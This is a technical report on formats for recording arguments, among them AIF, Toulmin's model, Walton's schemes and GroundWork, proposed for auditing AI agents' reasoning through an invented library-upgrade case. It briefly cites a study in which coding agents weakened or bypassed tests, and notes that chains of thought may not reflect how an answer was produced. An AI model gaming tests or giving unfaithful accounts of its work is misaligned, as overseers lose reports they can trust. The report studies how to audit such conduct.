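# Machine-readable argument representation for auditable AI reasoning

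## Why the reasoning of an AI system is hard to audit, and what an argument record is

An argument record is a stored, machine-readable account of a claim, the reasons and evidence for it, and the objections to it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have worked on formats for such records for more than two decades, with debates, legal cases and safety documents in mind. The formats may now have a new use in checking the reasoning of language models, which answer difficult questions, carry out long technical tasks, and commonly give reasons for their conclusions. Someone who has to act on a conclusion will want to check those reasons, which are usually written in prose.

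Reasoning written as prose is hard to check because, before judging whether the reasons are good, a reviewer has to work out exactly what the model claims, which sentences support the claim, and what the model ignored. Omissions are the hardest to find, since nothing in the text marks them. An agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, also produces a log of everything it did. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue in *LEDGER* that making a log visible is not enough to make it auditable. A flat list of events does not show which ones are relevant to a particular conclusion, so the reviewer has to start from the claim and reconstruct its support by hand.

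In one of their trial sessions, they asked a coding agent to extend NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, with a function that finds the shortest path through a given sequence of points. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked up how the library's existing functions treat missing points, changed its own function to match, added a test for the change and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run. The first run had covered the ordinary behaviour and the later test covered missing points, but a reader of the message could not tell which check supported which part of the claim.

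Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text is hard to audit. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a chain of thought that contained errors and asked them to find the faulty steps and their causes. Participants complained of length and repetition, and four of the nine could not trace premises to conclusions where the model had corrected itself or doubled back. This was a small online survey, but the complaint is easy to believe because a chain can run past a hundred steps. Many products summarise the chain or hide parts of it, and Chang and Chang (2026) observe in *TRACE* that it does not persist after the answer. A chain of thought also does not always reflect what produced the answer, and a record derived from it has the same fault.

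Some experimental evidence suggests that a different layout helps people check reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check solutions to school mathematics problems, some correct and some with a planted error. Readers of ordinary prose reasoning detected 73.5% of the errors. Readers of an interactive diagram, with values as nodes and operations as links, detected 85.6% and took about seven seconds less per problem. Readers of an interactive version of the plain text, which highlighted the key figures and showed one step at a time, detected 80.6%, which is more than half of the diagram's gain. The study therefore supports better presentation more firmly than it supports graphs. Its problems also took four to seven steps and had one right answer, which is true of few decisions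 at work.

A graph, unlike highlighting, can turn the relation between two facts into an item that a reviewer can check. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, give an invented example. An agent reports that its method scores 58.1 on a mathematics benchmark, up from a baseline of 52.3. A reviewer reruns the method, which takes about 40 minutes of computing, gets 58.1 again and is satisfied. Neither score is wrong, but the baseline came from a different version of the test data, so the comparison is invalid. Had the report listed the gain as a separate claim that depended on both scores, with the data version recorded beside each, a program could have found the mismatch in seconds. Qian and Ge add that such a graph does not guarantee truth. Whoever extracts the claims can lose their context, a link can be wrong, and the system under review has often produced the structure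 used to judge it.

### Arguments as data

In logic, an argument is a set of statements made up of a conclusion and the premises that give reasons for accepting it. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a sentence claiming that a new method beats the old one because it cuts running time by 40%. The cut in running time is the premise for the conclusion that the new method is better. The example also shows that ordinary wording can leave out assumptions, since the premise supports the conclusion only if speed is what matters. Once somebody has labelled the premises, conclusions and objections and connected them, the record takes the form of an argument graph, in which labelled nodes are joined by one-way links called directed edges.

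Two programs can share such a graph only if their makers agree on what it may contain and how to write it down. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of thing a record may contain and the relations allowed between them. For instance, it might allow claims and objections and require every objection to have a target. Software engineers more often speak of a metamodel, a specification of the elements and links that models of a given kind may use. The two terms come from different traditions but serve much the same purpose for arguments. An interchange format is an agreed file structure that lets one tool read what another wrote.

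Four general-purpose technologies lie beneath most of the specialised formats.

- RDF, the Resource Description Framework, expresses information as triples of subject, predicate and object, which together form a graph.
- OWL, the Web Ontology Language, supplies a vocabulary for defining classes and relations so precisely that software can draw inferences from the definitions.
- XML is a text format that encloses each piece of data in named tags, one inside another where necessary.
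- JSON is a lighter text format that stores data as lists and as names paired with values.

These formats can be combined freely, and an RDF graph can be stored in a JSON file. None of them is specific to argument, and they don't always suit it well. A triple in an RDF graph ordinarily counts as asserted, but the record of a dispute has to include claims that its writer rejects. *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, addresses this by allowing one triple to be the object of another. A file can then record that Bob claims Alice's surname is Liddell, while leaving open whether it is.

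### The library upgrade

One small example illustrates every concept that follows. A company's software handles card payments through a library, a package of code that somebody else maintains. Version 2 of the library has come out, and a coding agent has to decide whether the company can use it.

- The agent's conclusion is that version 2 is safe to deploy.
- Its first reason is that all tests passed.
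- Its second reason is that the maintainer says the change is compatible.
- One objection is that the tests never exercise refunds.
- Another objection is that a user reported a failed refund, which suggests that the version is not safe.

The two objections work differently. Pointing out that the tests never touch refunds challenges how much passing them shows, without denying that they passed or even that the version is safe. The failed refund, however, is a reason to think the version is unsafe. If the agent had written only that the tests had passed and the maintainer vouched for the change, both statements would have been true, but they might not have been enough to support its conclusion, and they would have left out both objections.

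The case is invented but ordinary. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counts 53,277 changes to dependencies (the libraries a program relies on), including version updates, in 33,596 code contributions written by agents. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 203 real upgrades that required repairs to the surrounding code. The best combination completed 100, using GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Of the 1,262 failed runs across all ten, 397 produced code that ran but behaved wrongly, and in 71 the agent had weakened or bypassed the tests. The paper also cites a case that Spotify reported in September 2026, in which an automated upgrade passed the company's existing safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users.

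"All tests passed" is weaker support than it sounds, even when nobody has tampered with the tests. Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026) explain in *BreakGuard* that a project's tests concentrate on the project's own logic and often replace outside libraries with stand-ins, so the real library code never runs. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) reports that Hejderup and Gousios found that a project's tests catch on average 47% of artificial faults in the libraries it uses directly and 35% in those it uses indirectly. Raj and colleagues also had language models, now well behind the best, write tests specifically to catch breaking changes in libraries. The most successful set caught 27 of 89 known breaking changes, and most of the 27 were crashes. A refund that appears to go through but never arrives would be a failure without a crash, the kind these tests mostly missed.

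### Writing a record, assessing it, having it audited

Three tasks are easy to run together here, and a format that serves one of them may be useless for another.

Generating a record means producing the conclusion, the reasons and, if it is done well, the objections. The agent may do this as it works, or a second program may extract the record afterwards from prose and logs. In LEDGER, a separate model reads a session's log afterwards, groups its entries and links them. Kim and colleagues regard the result as an interpretation that a reviewer may have to correct. They define six kinds of link, including one for support and one for checks, but none for an objection, so the failed refund would have no obvious place in the record.

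Assessing a record means judging whether it is well formed and whether its conclusion holds. A fixed program can detect a missing required field or a broken link, and *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) argues that a language model cannot replace such a program as a gate, however many defects it catches. Checking fields and links cannot show how much the maintainer's word is worth. Vasileiou and colleagues propose that a language model generate arguments and a separate solver with fixed rules compute which of them hold. In their medical example, a physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the solver recomputes the whole graph, which may reverse the recommendation to prescribe. This lets people challenge the result at a specific point. However, the solver can only evaluate the arguments it receives, so if nobody enters the gap in the tests, it will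 conclude that version 2 is safe.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards fixed beforehand. It distinguishes auditability from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand the system. An auditor may be able to examine a system that is neither transparent nor explainable, if the documents and logs exist and the auditor can access them. Independence is the most important part of the definition. A company's own staff can conduct an internal audit, but outsiders tend not to trust it, partly because the results are rarely shared outside the company. An agent that reviews its own record is assessing it rather than auditing it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks an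 agent's own narrative lowest among the kinds of audit evidence and leaves the final opinion to a named human with the authority to withhold it.

Auditors also need information that an argument does not contain by itself. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) mentions the version of the model that drafted a passage and the person who approved it. Auditors also need claims that can be settled. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would decide it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. "Version 2 is safe to deploy" can't be audited either until somebody specifies which release policy it has to meet, whether refunds fall within it, and whose logs count.

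### The standards and the question

The main kinds of standards that might hold an argument record are argument ontologies, assurance-case metamodels, provenance vocabularies and proof languages. All four predate current language models. Proposals designed with these models in mind have begun to appear, such as Chang and Chang's JSON schema, which is meant to serve as both a log and an interchange format.

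The question is whether existing standards, alone or combined, can record the reasoning behind a conclusion like the agent's in a form that an AI system can write and assess and an outsider can audit. This report covers one concept at a time, starting with claims and the inference steps that join them, then what justifies a step, objections, strength, and evidence and its origin. It then covers assurance cases, which combine these parts to support a decision. After that, it examines how well language models write and judge such records, whether a record reflects what actually produced the answer, and what an auditor can conclude from it.

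## Claims and inference steps as a graph

The Argument Interchange Format (AIF) stores an argument as a graph, with separate nodes for claims and inference steps. An inference step is the move from stated premises to a conclusion. Chang and Chang, who propose a newer format, call AIF the established schema for exchanging arguments in this form.

The Argument Interchange Format (AIF) began at a meeting in Budapest in September 2005. Several research groups had already written their own file formats for arguments, and *Towards an argument interchange format* (Chesñevar, McGinnis and colleagues, 2006) identifies two faults in them. Each format served one tool and adopted that tool's theory of argument. Most also did little more than link sentences in a diagram, which gave software agents nothing to process. The draft from the meeting was meant to let tools exchange arguments and to let software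 agents argue with each other in a shared language. Its contributors could not agree on a definition of "argument", so they defined its parts instead. The Argumentation Research Group at the University of Dundee later published a more specific version, *The Argument Interchange Format (AIF) Specification* (2011), which formally defines an AIF graph.

### Claims, steps and conflicts as nodes

AIF has two basic kinds of node. An information node (I-node) holds a statement, which may be a claim, premise or piece of data. A scheme node (S-node) represents a relation between other nodes and comes in three types.

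- An RA-node (rule application) is an inference step from premises to a conclusion.
- A CA-node (conflict application) records that one node conflicts with another.
- A PA-node (preference application) records that one node takes priority over another.

Edges have a direction but usually no label. Their meaning comes from the nodes they join. An edge from an I-node to an RA-node supplies a premise, and an edge from an RA-node to an I-node leads to the conclusion.

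These node types make up the Upper Ontology, which is one half of AIF. The other half, the Forms Ontology, lists the forms that nodes can "fulfil". These include roles, such as premise, conclusion and exception, and named patterns of reasoning, such as argument from expert opinion. "All tests passed" is always an I-node, but it is a premise only in relation to a step that uses it as one, so the conclusion of one step can be a premise of the next. AIF does not fix the list of patterns, so each tool can define its own.

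The specification defines an AIF graph as a simple directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E the set of edges. "Simple" means that no edge connects a node to itself and that at most one edge runs from any node to any other. The graph must meet six conditions.

1. Every node is an I-, RA-, CA- or PA-node: V = I ∪ RA ∪ CA ∪ PA.
2. No edge joins two I-nodes directly: E ⊆ (V × V) \ (I × I).
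3. Every scheme node has at least one edge coming in and at least one going out.
4. An RA-node has at least one premise and exactly one conclusion.
5. A PA-node has exactly one preferred element and exactly one dispreferred element, and these are different nodes.
6. A CA-node has exactly one conflicting element and exactly one conflicted element.

Chesñevar and colleagues justify the second condition by saying that nobody should connect two pieces of information without explaining why they are connected. The six conditions govern only the shape of the graph, so they allow irrelevant premises. They also allow two claims to support each other, because the draft deliberately accommodated theories of argument that permit cycles.

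### The library upgrade in AIF

The agent's case for version 2, including both objections, has twelve nodes and twelve edges. Each node happens to have exactly one outgoing edge, so a single column holds all the edges.

| Node | Content | Edge to |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | Version 2 is safe to deploy | CA3 |
| I2 | All tests passed | RA1 |
| I3 | The maintainer says the change is compatible | RA2 |
| I4 | The tests never exercise refunds | CA1 |
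| I5 | A user reported a failed refund | RA3 |
| I6 | Version 2 is not safe to deploy | CA2 |
| RA1 | Inference from the test results | I1 |
| RA2 | Inference from the maintainer's word | I1 |
| RA3 | Inference from the failed refund | I6 |
| CA1 | The gap in the tests conflicts with the inference from the test results | RA1 |
| CA2 | "Not safe" conflicts with "safe" | I1 |
| CA3 | "Safe" conflicts with "not safe" | I6 |

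Even in this small example, the writer must make choices that AIF leaves open. The agent's two reasons have separate RA-nodes because each offers some support on its own. A single RA-node with both premises would mean that they support the conclusion only together, and the objection about refunds would then count against the maintainer's word as well as the tests. Both graphs are valid, so a program that checks the six conditions cannot determine which one represents the agent's reasoning correctly.

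I6, the statement that the version is unsafe, is an addition. The failed refund in I5 is a reason to believe I6, but not quite the same claim. A shorter graph could connect I5 directly to I1 through a conflict node, but it would lose RA3, the inference from I5 to I6. Someone who wanted to reply that the user's card had expired, so the failure proved nothing about version 2, would then have no step to attack.

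The contradiction between I1 and I6 needs two conflict nodes because the 2011 specification treats every conflict as one-directional. The 2006 draft used a single CA-node with edges both ways. Such a node has two conflicting elements, which the sixth condition forbids, so a file that correctly follows the draft can fail a check against the later version. An auditor would need to know which version a record is meant to follow.

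A reviewer who thinks that the failed refund outweighs the maintainer's word can add a PA-node, with an edge from RA3 and an edge to RA2. This is one of the rare places where unlabelled edges are ambiguous. An edge from an RA-node to a PA-node could mean either that the inference is preferred or that its conclusion is the preference, and only the Forms Ontology specifies which. The graph only records the reviewer's preference. Other software has to work out the consequences, for instance after translating the graph into ASPIC+, a formal framework for computing which conclusions remain justified.

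### Why a step is a node

Many diagrams draw a step as an arrow, but in an ordinary graph one arrow cannot point at another. If RA1 were an arrow from I2 to I1, the objection that the tests never exercise refunds would have to point at I1 or I2, although it denies neither statement. The objection is to the step between them, which AIF represents as a node that the objection can point at. The Argumentation Research Group uses the example of Dr. Phil, an expert in psychology, who says that tipping lowers self-esteem. Somebody concludes from this that tipping does lower self-esteem. The objection that Dr. Phil is unreliable points at the inference and leaves open whether the conclusion is true for some other reason.

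An RA-node can also carry a label for the argument pattern it follows. RA2, for example, could be labelled as an argument from expert opinion, a pattern that has a list of expected premises and known exceptions. Software could then use the label to detect that the record lacks the premise that the maintainer is an expert on refunds, or to search a thousand records for conclusions that rest only on someone's testimony. A step can also be the conclusion of another step. If a passing test suite is sufficient under the company's release policy, another RA-node can lead from the policy to RA1 and justify that inference.

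The drawback of these graphs is their size. Five statements became twelve nodes, and real debates produce far more. *The Argument Web* (Reed, Budzynska and colleagues, 2017), an overview of AIF and the tools built on it, reports that the graph of one 45-minute radio debate has about 500 components. It found point-and-click browsing convenient up to around 100 components and confusing beyond that. A long agent session could easily exceed 100 components, so its reviewers would need software that shows them one part of the graph at a time.

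Another design is to label the edges. *GroundWork* (2026), a system in which people and language models work on arguments drawn from a set of documents, gives every edge a type and fixes which types of node it may join. A program can then check each edge against a table, without inferring what the edge means. RDF 1.2, which lets one triple be the object of another, would also let an objection point at a link. For an auditor, the choice of design matters less than whether the record represents the inference step in a form that an objection can refer to.

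### Adding the speakers

The core of AIF stores the arguments that come out of a discussion but not the discussion itself. An auditor may also need to know who made a claim and what prompted it. Reed and colleagues describe an extension that records this information with three more types of node. An L-node holds a locution, a report that somebody said something. A TA-node (transition application) joins a locution to its reply. A YA-node (illocutionary application) joins a locution to its content and records what the speaker was doing, such as asserting or challenging.

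Suppose the agent tells a reviewer that version 2 is safe, the reviewer asks why, and the agent answers that all tests passed. The exchange has three L-nodes, with a TA-node between each remark and the next. YA-nodes for asserting link the agent's two remarks to I1 and I2, and a YA-node for challenging links the reviewer's question to I1. The agent's second remark is a reason, rather than a plain report, because it answers the challenge. The extension therefore adds a YA-node for arguing that leads from the TA-node between question and answer to RA1. Attaching the act of arguing to a transition is the central idea of Inference Anchoring Theory (IAT), the theory of dialogue behind the extension.

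L-nodes are a special kind of I-node, so a report of what someone said can be a premise. For example, "The maintainer says the change is compatible" could be an L-node, and "the change is compatible" a separate I-node. The record would then separate what the maintainer said from whether it is true.

Later extensions added speakers. *Trichotomic Argumentation Representation* (Göttlinger and Schröder, 2018) describes the Social Argument Interchange Format (S-AIF), which links each locution to its author and whose developers used these links to measure participation and group authors who agree. Göttlinger and Schröder's own format, T-AIF, adds weights for how much participants trust each other and how strongly each is committed to a claim. They also removed the preference nodes, because they held that preferences belong to individuals and not to a shared graph, and replaced YA- and TA-nodes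 with labelled edges. Reed and colleagues had recommended that extensions build around the core of AIF without changing it, so that every tool can still read the common part. A tool that relies on preference or illocutionary nodes will not find them in a T-AIF file.

### Databases, OWL files and corpora

AIF is an abstract model, and its developers call each concrete version of it a reification. *Laying the foundations for a World Wide Argument Web* (Rahwan, Zablith and Reed, 2007) defines one in RDF Schema, a simple language for defining classes of RDF data. It describes a web of linked arguments in which a user could search for every argument for the Iraq war that relied on expert assessments of Iraq's weapons, then follow links to the objections. *Representing and Classifying Arguments on the Semantic Web*, by Rahwan, Banihashemi and colleagues, uses OWL instead, so their software can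 work out which pattern an argument fits and find indirect support along a chain of steps. If a test log supported "all tests passed", and that claim supported deploying version 2, such a program could return the log as indirect support for deployment.

These concrete versions do not always enforce the abstract model's conditions. Chesñevar and colleagues admitted that their draft XML schema could not express the ban on direct edges between I-nodes, and left the receiving program to check it. The OWL version has a similar gap. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2018), in *AIF-EL*, tested the 2012 OWL file, then still the only one available. A checking tool reported four errors and 277 violations of OWL 2 EL, a restricted form of OWL that keeps the main reasoning tasks fast. Their corrected file conforms to OWL 2 EL partly because they removed the requirements on how many items a relation may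 have, the kind of requirement needed to express rules such as "exactly one conclusion".

Even unrestricted OWL is a poor tool for finding omissions, because an OWL reasoner treats missing information as unknown. Given a step with no conclusion, it infers that an unstated conclusion exists and reports no error. SHACL, a W3C language for testing whether RDF data has a required shape, works better.

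The most widely used implementation is AIFdb, a database at Dundee. It consists of a database schema and web services that add and retrieve nodes and convert arguments to and from other tools' formats (Centre for Argument Technology, 2013). In 2007, the largest collection of analysed arguments held about 500. Reed and colleagues report that at the start of 2017, AIFdb held 11,000 arguments with 60,000 claims in 14 languages, and that nine laboratories had organised much of the material into more than 70 corpora.

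Researchers are still releasing annotated corpora. *MAD* (Maguire, Schad and colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus in which four groups discussed a survival problem, once in English and once in their native language, with the speakers' moves annotated according to IAT. The AIF standard has changed less. ARG:dundee's web page *Contributing to the Argument Interchange Format*, last updated in September 2021, lists the spring 2012 version as current. The AIFdb corpora that Reed and colleagues mention cover fields such as mediation, teaching, politics and broadcast debate. These corpora show that AIF can represent human argument on a large scale, but they provide little evidence of how well it would suit an agent's test runs and logs.

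### xAIF and unfinished graphs

Software that extracts arguments from text works in stages, and the graph may break AIF's conditions until the last stage is complete. *The Open Argument Mining Framework* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) presents seventeen software modules that users can chain together. In a typical chain, one module divides a transcript by speaker, the next cuts each turn into short units, another rewrites the units as propositions, and the last looks for inferences and conflicts between them. Every module reads and writes xAIF, a JSON extension of AIF, because Gemechu and colleagues judged AIF's conditions too strict for graphs that are built piece by piece.

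An xAIF graph may be underspecified, meaning that it breaks some of AIF's conditions because parts are still missing. It may also be overspecified, meaning that it holds markup AIF has no place for, such as tags that link each locution to its span of the original text. An agent that records its reasoning as it works would need the same freedom to leave parts missing. For example, it might record test results, start an inference step from them, and reach a conclusion only after reading the maintainer's notes. Plain AIF accepts a test result on its own but not an inference step without a conclusion.

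Gemechu and colleagues print a short sample of xAIF to show how their software handles it. The sample has two locutions (nodes 0 and 1), two I-nodes (2 and 3), one RA-node (4) and four edges.

| Edge | What it joins | Under AIF's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 2 | Locution to I-node | Needs a YA-node between them |
| 1 → 3 | Locution to I-node | Needs a YA-node between them |
| 2 → 4 | I-node to RA-node | Valid |
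| 2 → 3 | I-node to I-node | Breaks condition 2 |

No edge leaves node 4, so the inference has a premise but no conclusion, which breaks conditions 3 and 4. The most likely cause is a mistake in the last edge, which starts at node 2. Starting it at node 4 instead would give the inference a conclusion and remove the forbidden link.

The sample still parses, meaning that software can read it into memory and every edge refers to a node that exists. Conformance is stricter because the graph must also meet the conditions of the standard, and xAIF deliberately does not require it. An outsider cannot tell from the sample whether the graph is unfinished or finished but wrong. A format for agents could easily solve this by giving each record a status field, draft or final, and having a fixed program test all six conditions before the status can change to final.

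Some recent systems enforce the graph structure before a reader sees the output. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes preprocessing steps that impose a consistent graph on what the language model extracts, and *GroundWork* limits changes to a fixed list of operations. Neither method guarantees that the model has chosen the right premise.

### The Arguments Ontology

*Ontologies, Arguments, and Large-Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper by Beverley, Franda and colleagues, proposes an alternative called the Arguments Ontology, or ARGO. They fault AIF for confusing the content of a sentence with what that content is about. ARGO separates a sentence, its content and whatever carries it, so an English sentence and its German translation can share the same content, and one sentence can have copies in two files. ARGO extends Basic Formal Ontology, an international standard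 that defines very general classes such as object and process.

ARGO also treats the inference step as an item. An "act of inferring" takes the contents of sentences as premises and produces the content of another as the conclusion. ARGO also separates affirming a statement on the basis of evidence from accepting it for the sake of argument. This would help with model output, which often includes suppositions made to see what follows, and core AIF has no node type for a supposition. But Beverley and colleagues describe inferring as a step that someone takes because they believe the conclusion is justified. Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, and an audit format would do better not to depend on the answer.

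Beverley and colleagues propose using ARGO to check facts in model output, though they report no experiment. Fact-checkers commonly label a piece of evidence as supporting or opposing a claim. Beverley and colleagues would add the whole argument that the claim and the evidence each belong to, in what they call a blueprint, and let a reasoner derive further relations. If evidence e opposes claim c, the reasoner should infer that the argument containing e also opposes c. Conversely, they suggest that if one argument opposes another, some statement in the first opposes some statement in the second.

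Both rules have counterexamples. Beverley and colleagues themselves note that "Tom is at home" normally opposes "Tom is at the grocery store", but not if the argument for the first statement is that Tom lives in the grocery store. The library upgrade provides a counterexample to the reverse rule. An argument that the tests skip refunds, and therefore prove little about payments, opposes the agent's argument from the test results but denies no statement in it, so a reasoner that searched for the opposed statement would pick the wrong target. ARGO's "opposes" relation holds between sentence contents, and the blueprints extend it to whole arguments. To represent this objection, the relation would also have to apply to acts of inferring.

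### The case for one hub

The main practical argument for AIF is that it reduces the number of translators needed between argument formats. Translating directly between every pair of n formats, in both directions, takes n(n − 1) translators. Translating each format to and from a central one takes 2n. The totals are equal for three formats, but ten formats need 90 translators directly and 20 through a central format. The Argumentation Research Group states the saving more loosely, as n translators instead of n².

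Parts of this hub exist. AIFdb can import and export files from Carneades, a tool with roots in legal argument, and Rationale, an argument-mapping program. *Argument Maps*, a page from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, provides a stylesheet that converts diagrams from a general drawing program into AIF. Dstl calls the conversion relatively straightforward for maps whose boxes already stand for AIF nodes, which means the person who drew the map has already interpreted the argument.

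According to the specification, a common frame of reference does not solve the problem of common meaning, because it presupposes that developers already understand the core in the same way. The 2006 draft contains an example of how their understanding can differ. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, the rebuttal gives the circumstances in which the claim would not hold. Chesñevar and colleagues could not tell from Toulmin's book whether the rebuttal attacks the claim or the warrant, the general rule that makes the evidence relevant, and they wanted AIF to be able to represent either reading.

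Suppose a Toulmin-style record of the upgrade contained the rebuttal "unless the tests miss a payment function". One translator might turn it into a conflict with I1, and another into a conflict with RA1. Both graphs would be valid AIF but record different objections.

Two inference nodes (RA-nodes) can mean different things but look the same in a file, unless it also records how each was made. One of the modules that Gemechu and colleagues released writes an RA-node where it finds textual entailment, meaning that one sentence follows from another. A human analyst writes an RA-node where a speaker offered one statement as a reason for another. Speakers often give reasons that don't entail their conclusions, and many entailments are between statements that no one offered as reason and conclusion.

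Developers also keep creating new formats. Lenz (2022) built Arguebuf to get around limitations of AIF, and *GroundWork* defines its own graph. Chang and Chang object that AIF records an argument's structure but not its adjudication, meaning which standard somebody applied to it and what they decided. This is true of AIF's core, the part that every tool had to share. Outside the core, the 2006 draft listed strength and acceptability as optional node attributes, and one of its reifications stored whether each argument had been defeated.

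A hub would still save work for AI records, because the same structural checks and viewing tools could serve every format that translates into it. To preserve meaning as well, its maintainers would need test records whose correct translations people had agreed on in advance. The library upgrade could be one of these records, and CA1 should still point at RA1 after the record is translated into any other format and back.

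## What licenses a step: warrants, schemes and proofs

In the AIF graph of the library upgrade, the node RA1 records that the agent inferred safety from the test results, but not why passing tests should show that version 2 is safe. Toulmin called the general rule that justifies such a step a warrant. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, sorted such steps into recurring patterns and gave each pattern a list of questions. Logicians require the step to follow a fixed rule that never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and a machine can check whether the step follows the rule.

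### Toulmin's six roles

Toulmin published his model in *The Uses of Argument* in 1958. It divides an argument by the job each part does.

| Role | Job | In the library upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assertion at stake | Version 2 is safe to deploy |
| Grounds | Evidence for the claim | All tests passed |
| Warrant | General rule that makes the grounds relevant | Passing tests indicate safe behaviour |
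| Backing | Support for the warrant | Earlier upgrades that passed the tests worked in use |
| Qualifier | Limit on the claim's strength or scope | Presumably |
| Toulmin's rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim may not hold | Unless the tests miss a payment function |

The agent stated only the claim and the grounds. The other four entries are reconstructions, and the backing may not be true of this company. A project's tests catch a low proportion of the faults in its libraries, which gives some reason to doubt the warrant too.

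Separating the roles lets a reviewer say exactly where they disagree. They can accept that the tests passed but dispute the warrant, or accept the warrant but ask for its backing. The agent's other reason, the maintainer's word, needs a different warrant, perhaps that maintainers know whether their own changes are compatible. That warrant's backing would be the maintainer's record with earlier releases, which is independent of the company's tests.

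AIF has no node type for a warrant, so whoever writes the record must choose where to put it. It can be a second premise of RA1, the pattern that RA1 fulfils in the Forms Ontology, or a premise of another step that leads to RA1. A critic can deny a warrant directly if it is written as a premise, because it then has its own node. If the warrant exists only as a pattern in the Forms Ontology, it lies outside the argument, and the critic can object only to RA1.

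Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that an argument's warrants cannot all be written as premises. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument and asks Achilles why the conclusion follows. Achilles adds, as another premise, that it does. The tortoise then asks why the conclusion follows from the longer list, and this repeats without end. At some point a reasoner has to use a rule instead of adding it to the premises. A record format therefore needs some rules that are listed without supporting arguments, and an auditor needs to be able to look them up.

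### Walton's schemes and their critical questions

An argument scheme is a recurring pattern of fallible reasoning, paired with critical questions about where that pattern tends to fail. Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman (2017), in *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation*, take an example from a BBC radio debate on debt. A speaker argued that an economy has to reward certain behaviour to run smoothly, and cited South Korea, which encouraged saving as it grew. They classify this as an argument from example, which infers a general link between two properties from one case that has both. One critical question for this scheme is whether the premise is true.

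The maintainer's statement fits Walton's scheme for argument from expert opinion, which runs roughly as follows.

- E is an expert in a domain that includes proposition A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore, A is plausibly true.

Here E is the maintainer and A is "the change is compatible". Filling in the scheme reveals a gap in the graph. RA2 leads from the maintainer's word straight to "version 2 is safe to deploy", but the scheme supports only the conclusion that the change is compatible. Moving from compatible to safe is a separate step, and the maintainer's expertise does not support it. For example, a library can keep every function's name and inputs and still mishandle refunds.

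Walton gave the scheme six critical questions.

| Critical question | For the maintainer |
|---|---|
| How credible is E as an expert? | How well does the maintainer know the refund code? |
| Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Is the statement about the library, or about a payment system the maintainer has never seen? |
| What did E assert that implies A? | Did the release notes promise compatibility, or only that no function had disappeared? |
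| Is E personally reliable? | Did earlier "compatible" releases break users' software? |
| Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Do other developers who use the library agree? |
| Does E's assertion rest on evidence? | Did the maintainer run existing customers' code against version 2? |

A program can attach these questions automatically once RA2 is labeled correctly. But the list is generic, and only someone who knows the company's business would think to ask about refunds.

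A format also has to specify how an unanswered question affects an argument. If any question suspends the conclusion, a critic can block every argument just by asking one. Carneades, the tool with roots in legal argument, has three settings for this: an ordinary premise needs support from the start, an assumption stands until somebody questions it, and an exception counts only once somebody shows that it holds. The maintainer's expertise could be an ordinary premise, the existence of evidence behind the statement an assumption, and the maintainer's unreliability an exception.

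### Premises that nobody stated

The agent never wrote that passing tests indicate safe behaviour, so anyone assessing the record has to supply a warrant, and competent analysts could supply different ones.

- "Passing tests indicate safe behaviour" makes the gap in the refund tests a serious objection.
- "Company policy permits any version that passes the tests" makes the gap irrelevant to the step. A critic would have to attack the policy, or point out that "permitted" does not mean "safe".
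- "A version that passes its tests cannot fail" makes the step a deduction, but the rule is plainly false. An analyst who supplies it has made the agent's argument weaker than it was.

Contract law offers some evidence of how often people disagree about missing premises. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled examples from a dataset built on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage with a hypothesis. The researchers labelled the hypothesis as entailed only if it could not be false while the passage was true, as contradicted only if the two could not both be true, and otherwise as neutral. One passage limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. This does not strictly entail a ban on uses other than those stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose.

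They changed 109 labels, 89 of them from entailed or contradicted to neutral. In many of these cases, the original label depended on an assumption that was not in the passage. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of labels and mostly disagreed about whether the passage was sufficient for the hypothesis. The annotators chose a label without writing out the missing assumption, and they would probably have agreed less often on its wording.

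An argument record should therefore mark each premise as stated or supplied, and name whoever supplied it. AIF's dialogue extension partly indicates this, because a stated premise should be linked to a locution. But if that link is missing, a reader cannot tell whether the speaker left the premise out or the analyst forgot to add the link. An explicit field would remove the doubt. If two analysts supply different warrants, the record can keep both as separate inference steps.

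### GroundWork

*GroundWork* is a working system with such a field. Its graph has a node type for each of Toulmin's six roles and a seventh, the theme, which analysts can use to group nodes. Each node stores its text, type, provenance, assessment (such as confirmed, questioned or rejected) and origin, which records whether the system extracted the node from the documents or someone added it later.

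The edge types follow Toulmin closely. Edges run from grounds, qualifiers and warrants to claims, and from backing to warrants, while a rebuttal node may target a claim, its grounds or a warrant. In the library upgrade, the test results, the maintainer's statement and a warrant for each would all point at "version 2 is safe to deploy", and the edges would not record which warrant belonged to which evidence. AIF avoids this ambiguity by giving each reason its own RA-node.

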